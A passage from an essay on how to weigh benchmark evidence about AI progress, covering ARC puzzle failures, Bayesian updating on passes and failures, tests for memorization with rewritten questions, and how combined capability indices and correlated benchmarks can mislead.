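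A counterexample also has to be a task people can reliably do. David Mathers, who has a PhD from Oxford, tried an ARC puzzle and couldn't solve it in a few minutes. Bouchard then tried the same puzzle and missed one of its rules. Mathers pointed out that a general intelligence can evidently fail some of these puzzles. So o3's failures count against it only because it succeeded so rarely.

A single failed attempt is even weaker evidence. Bouchard reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had failed at the word game hangman twice, once denying that "butterfly" contains a B. West tried the game with the same model and it worked. The two results suggest that the model could play hangman but did so unreliably, which is still a real fault.

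When a score stays flat across several models, the ability may not have improved. The cause could also be a floor effect, a harness that holds every model back, or a separate skill that developers haven't worked on. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation for the flat score | What testers should find |
|---|---|
| No improvement | Scores for individual steps, other harnesses and related tests are flat too |
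| Floor effect | Newer models get more steps right, or do better on easier versions |
| Poor harness | The same model does much better in a different set-up |
| Separate skill | Other tests improve, and this one improves once developers train for it |

### What a pass can show

According to Bouchard, failing the test rules out AGI, but passing it doesn't establish AGI. This is reasonable, but if failing makes AGI less likely, passing must make it at least slightly more likely.

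An invented example shows how lopsided the two effects can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is generally intelligent, and that a system without general intelligence would still pass half the time, perhaps because it had practised. The effect of the result depends on how often a generally intelligent system would pass:

| Chance that a generally intelligent system passes | Chance of general intelligence after a pass | After a failure |
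|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 13% | 6% |

In the first row, as Bouchard says, a failure is nearly conclusive evidence against general intelligence, and a pass is only mild evidence for it. In the second, neither result is strong evidence. Mathers's objection matters because failing a test that many people also fail doesn't rule out general intelligence as decisively.

People can also read too much into a pass. When the o3 preview did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, ARC Prize called it "a genuine breakthrough" and said the system could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. But the preview had trained on most of the dataset. The public o3, which ARC Prize believed had probably had some indirect exposure to the dataset, failed the next version of the puzzles. Models that reason at length went on to do well on later versions too, so the advance was real, but it was narrower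 than ARC Prize first described.

### How much a flat score should change an opinion

Suppose exam results have risen while scores on a human-easy test have stayed flat. The newer model may have memorized exam answers, or it may have really improved, but only at that kind of exam. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation based on how likely it made the result.

Start with even odds. A flat human-easy score has a probability of 0.95 if the exam gains are memorized, and 0.8 if they are real but narrow. The chance of memorization becomes

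0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) = 54%

The flat score hardly matters, because both explanations predicted it. Now suppose that, instead, someone writes fresh versions of the exam questions and the newer model's score falls. This has a probability of 0.9 if the gains are memorized. If they are real it has a probability of only 0.1, which allows for new questions that happen to be harder. From even odds, the chance of memorization becomes

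0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

If the score had not fallen, the chance would have been 10%. It would take 13 independent flat scores on human-easy tasks to move the odds as far as this one fall did.

The flat score is stronger evidence against a third explanation, that the model has improved broadly. Suppose each explanation starts with a one-third chance, and a flat score has a probability of 0.4 under broad improvement, because a floor effect might hide the gain. After a flat score, memorization has a 44% chance, narrow improvement 37% and broad improvement 19%. Bouchard's evidence was therefore a reasonable basis for doubting that AI had improved broadly, but a poor one for saying that the exam gains were fake.

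### Testing for memorization with new questions

In 2019, before language models became popular, researchers built new versions of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and compared scores on the old and new pictures. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did the same for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which top models scored over 95%. Its 1,000 new problems, known as GSM1k, had to resemble the old ones in the share of people who solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

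According to *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorization. But the new problems could have been harder in some way that nobody had matched. *Excess Separability* proposes checking whether surface features can tell the two sets apart better than chance. If they can't, the matching worked.

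Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the rewriting in *VeRA* and added controls for this problem. A language model turns each question into a template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks with suitable values, and a program that calculates the answer. For example, "Alice has five apples and gives two to Bob" becomes a template for any two names and any two suitable numbers. The program must produce the original answer when given the original values. Experts then solved all 220 of the harder questions and found nothing to correct.

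Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five attempts per question. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a set of problems that are at least as hard but have circulated much less.

| Test | Original questions | Fresh versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
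| Beyond-AIME (hard, little circulated) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, circulated for less time) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, widely circulated) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

When questions were rewritten, scores fell clearly only on those that were both hard and widely available, and they fell twice as far for the older competition. All 16 models did worse on both AIME sets. If rewriting simply made questions harder, Beyond-AIME scores should also have fallen clearly. The pattern was the same when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the questions instead of GPT-5. One model solved the original problem about a square grid, then treated the grid in the new version as square when it wasn't.

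This is strong evidence that familiarity inflated the AIME scores, but the amount is less certain than the confidence interval for the 2024 drop (11.4 to 17.0 points) suggests. The interval accounts for differences between models but not between problems, and there were only 30 problems. Cheng and colleagues also say that only the developers' training data could confirm a leak. They suggest repeating the comparison with problems published after the models' training ended, where no drop should appear.

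The drop is also far too small to make the AIME results an illusion. The models kept 83% of their original score on fresh versions. The Bayesian example treated a fall as all or nothing, but the size of a real fall matters. If the models had only memorized answers, changing the numbers should have reduced their score to almost zero.

To measure progress, testers would need to give an older model and a newer one both the original questions and fresh versions of them. Suppose the older model scores 20% on the originals and 18% on the fresh versions, and the newer one scores 84% and 70%. The gain is 64 points on the originals and 52 on the fresh versions, so about four-fifths of the apparent progress is real. Entirely new problems would be a stricter test, because a fresh version uses the same method as the original, and a model may do well because it has seen that method worked out.

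GSM8K's problems have circulated even more widely than AIME's, yet rewriting them made no difference to scores because the models could solve them anyway. A leaked answer raises a score only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. An unchanged score therefore shows that the score is sound, although answers may still have leaked.

Familiarity can also help models without supplying the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with identically structured tasks about invented ones, and accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented versions. The models seldom gave the real-world answer by mistake, so they were not just copying something they remembered. They seem to reason better about familiar material, which matters to anyone who wants a model to work with a company's unpublished documents.

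A more direct check is to hide part of a test question and ask a model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three restored the missing part much less often for newly generated problems than for those in existing benchmarks. This suggests the models had seen some of the public questions, but it doesn't show how much that helped them.

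### Testing whether a gain is narrow

Testing for narrowness takes other task families, ideally ones that the testers chose before seeing any results.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for about half of the variation, and models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others. SimpleBench, which is easy for people, had a weight of 0.27 on this dimension, close to the 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. Models that did well on SimpleBench therefore also tended to do well on expert tests.

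Epoch AI offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker dimension of the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at computer-based work and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the gains hadn't fully carried over to other areas.

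Progress is real in both worlds, but the two worlds imply different things about tasks that nobody has trained models for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract more attention when top models do badly on them, so the famous ones are not a fair sample of unusual tasks.

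ARC-AGI-2 was a test of this kind when it came out, and the early scores were evidence for the contingent world. The later rise in scores doesn't settle the question, because developers had time to practise before it. Bouchard, following Chollet, suspects that companies train away each known embarrassing mistake, and that a slightly different prompt brings it back. This is easy to check by rewriting the prompt, as Cheng and colleagues did with AIME.

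### Testing whether the scale created the trend

The easiest of these tests is to plot the same results on another scale. Suppose three successive models score 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, and the log-odds of success rise by almost the same amount each time. The apparent slowdown comes from measuring progress in percentage points, where the second gain is half the first.

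The choice of scale can also make progress appear to accelerate. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 150 for GPT-5. When the index came out, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that estimate, the 20-point rise corresponds to about four doublings, or a roughly 16-fold increase in the time horizon. Steady progress on the index would therefore look like acceleration on a chart of time horizons.

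Changing the scale never changes which of two models has the higher score on a test. If a newer model's lead disappears, the cause must be something else, such as different questions or a different harness.

### What combined indices add

Floor effects and saturation keep any single benchmark from tracking progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem. The index applies the formula that Liu and colleagues use in BRIDGE to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

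The method can compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, every benchmark separates models equally sharply (a = 1). Model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%, so B is two units more capable. B scores 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts C one unit above its difficulty and four units above A. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the old benchmark and A about 5% on the new one, and testers could check both predictions.

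Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The resulting capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while individual benchmarks with enough data typically accounted for 62%. So a combined index summarizes general progress better than most single tests, and is much less affected by one odd result.

Where a floor effect makes scores like Bouchard's zeros uninformative, the index relies on easier benchmarks to tell the models apart.

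But the index can't address the critic's main complaint. Epoch AI now uses 59 benchmarks, of which only a few, such as ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and SimpleBench, are designed to be easy for people. The index would rise even if models improved only on the others. People also mostly do well on ARC puzzles and badly on graduate-level science, while many models have done the opposite, and a single number can't describe both patterns. The scores that the index predicts wrongly are more useful. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test with pictures. A model that did far worse than predicted on every test that is easy for people would support the critic's argument.

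The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. As with equally weighted families, splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

### When benchmarks share a bias

Fifty-nine benchmarks are not 59 independent pieces of evidence. If developers train for well-known tests, scores on all of them may be too high together, and averaging can't remove an error that every benchmark shares. For n benchmarks whose errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the number of independent benchmarks that would give an equally precise average is

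n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, 59 benchmarks are equivalent to about two independent ones. Even if the correlation is 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than nine. Nobody knows the true correlation, but adding another popular mathematics test probably does little to reduce the uncertainty.

Agreement between two indices can be misleading for the same reason. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between Epoch's index and one built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a few tests. It is weaker evidence that the scores reflect useful ability, since the same training habits could raise both indices.

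Epoch AI notes that benchmarks also correlate more strongly when they cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stricter test of whether two benchmarks measure the same thing.

The apparent speed-up in 2024 may reflect a bias that the measures share. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale became almost twice as fast around April 2024. METR's horizons also began growing faster that year, and Ho and colleagues describe the two findings as consistent. The explanation offered for METR's speed-up is tasks that separate models more sharply, and Lewis extends it to Epoch's index. Ho and colleagues' method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

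The critic's evidence has the same weakness. One organization made all three versions of ARC and chose the tasks for each in the same way, so a model's failures on all three at launch are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three. To count as independent evidence, the 13 flat scores in the Bayesian example would have to come from different test makers, with different formats and harnesses, and from tasks that nobody had chosen because models failed them.
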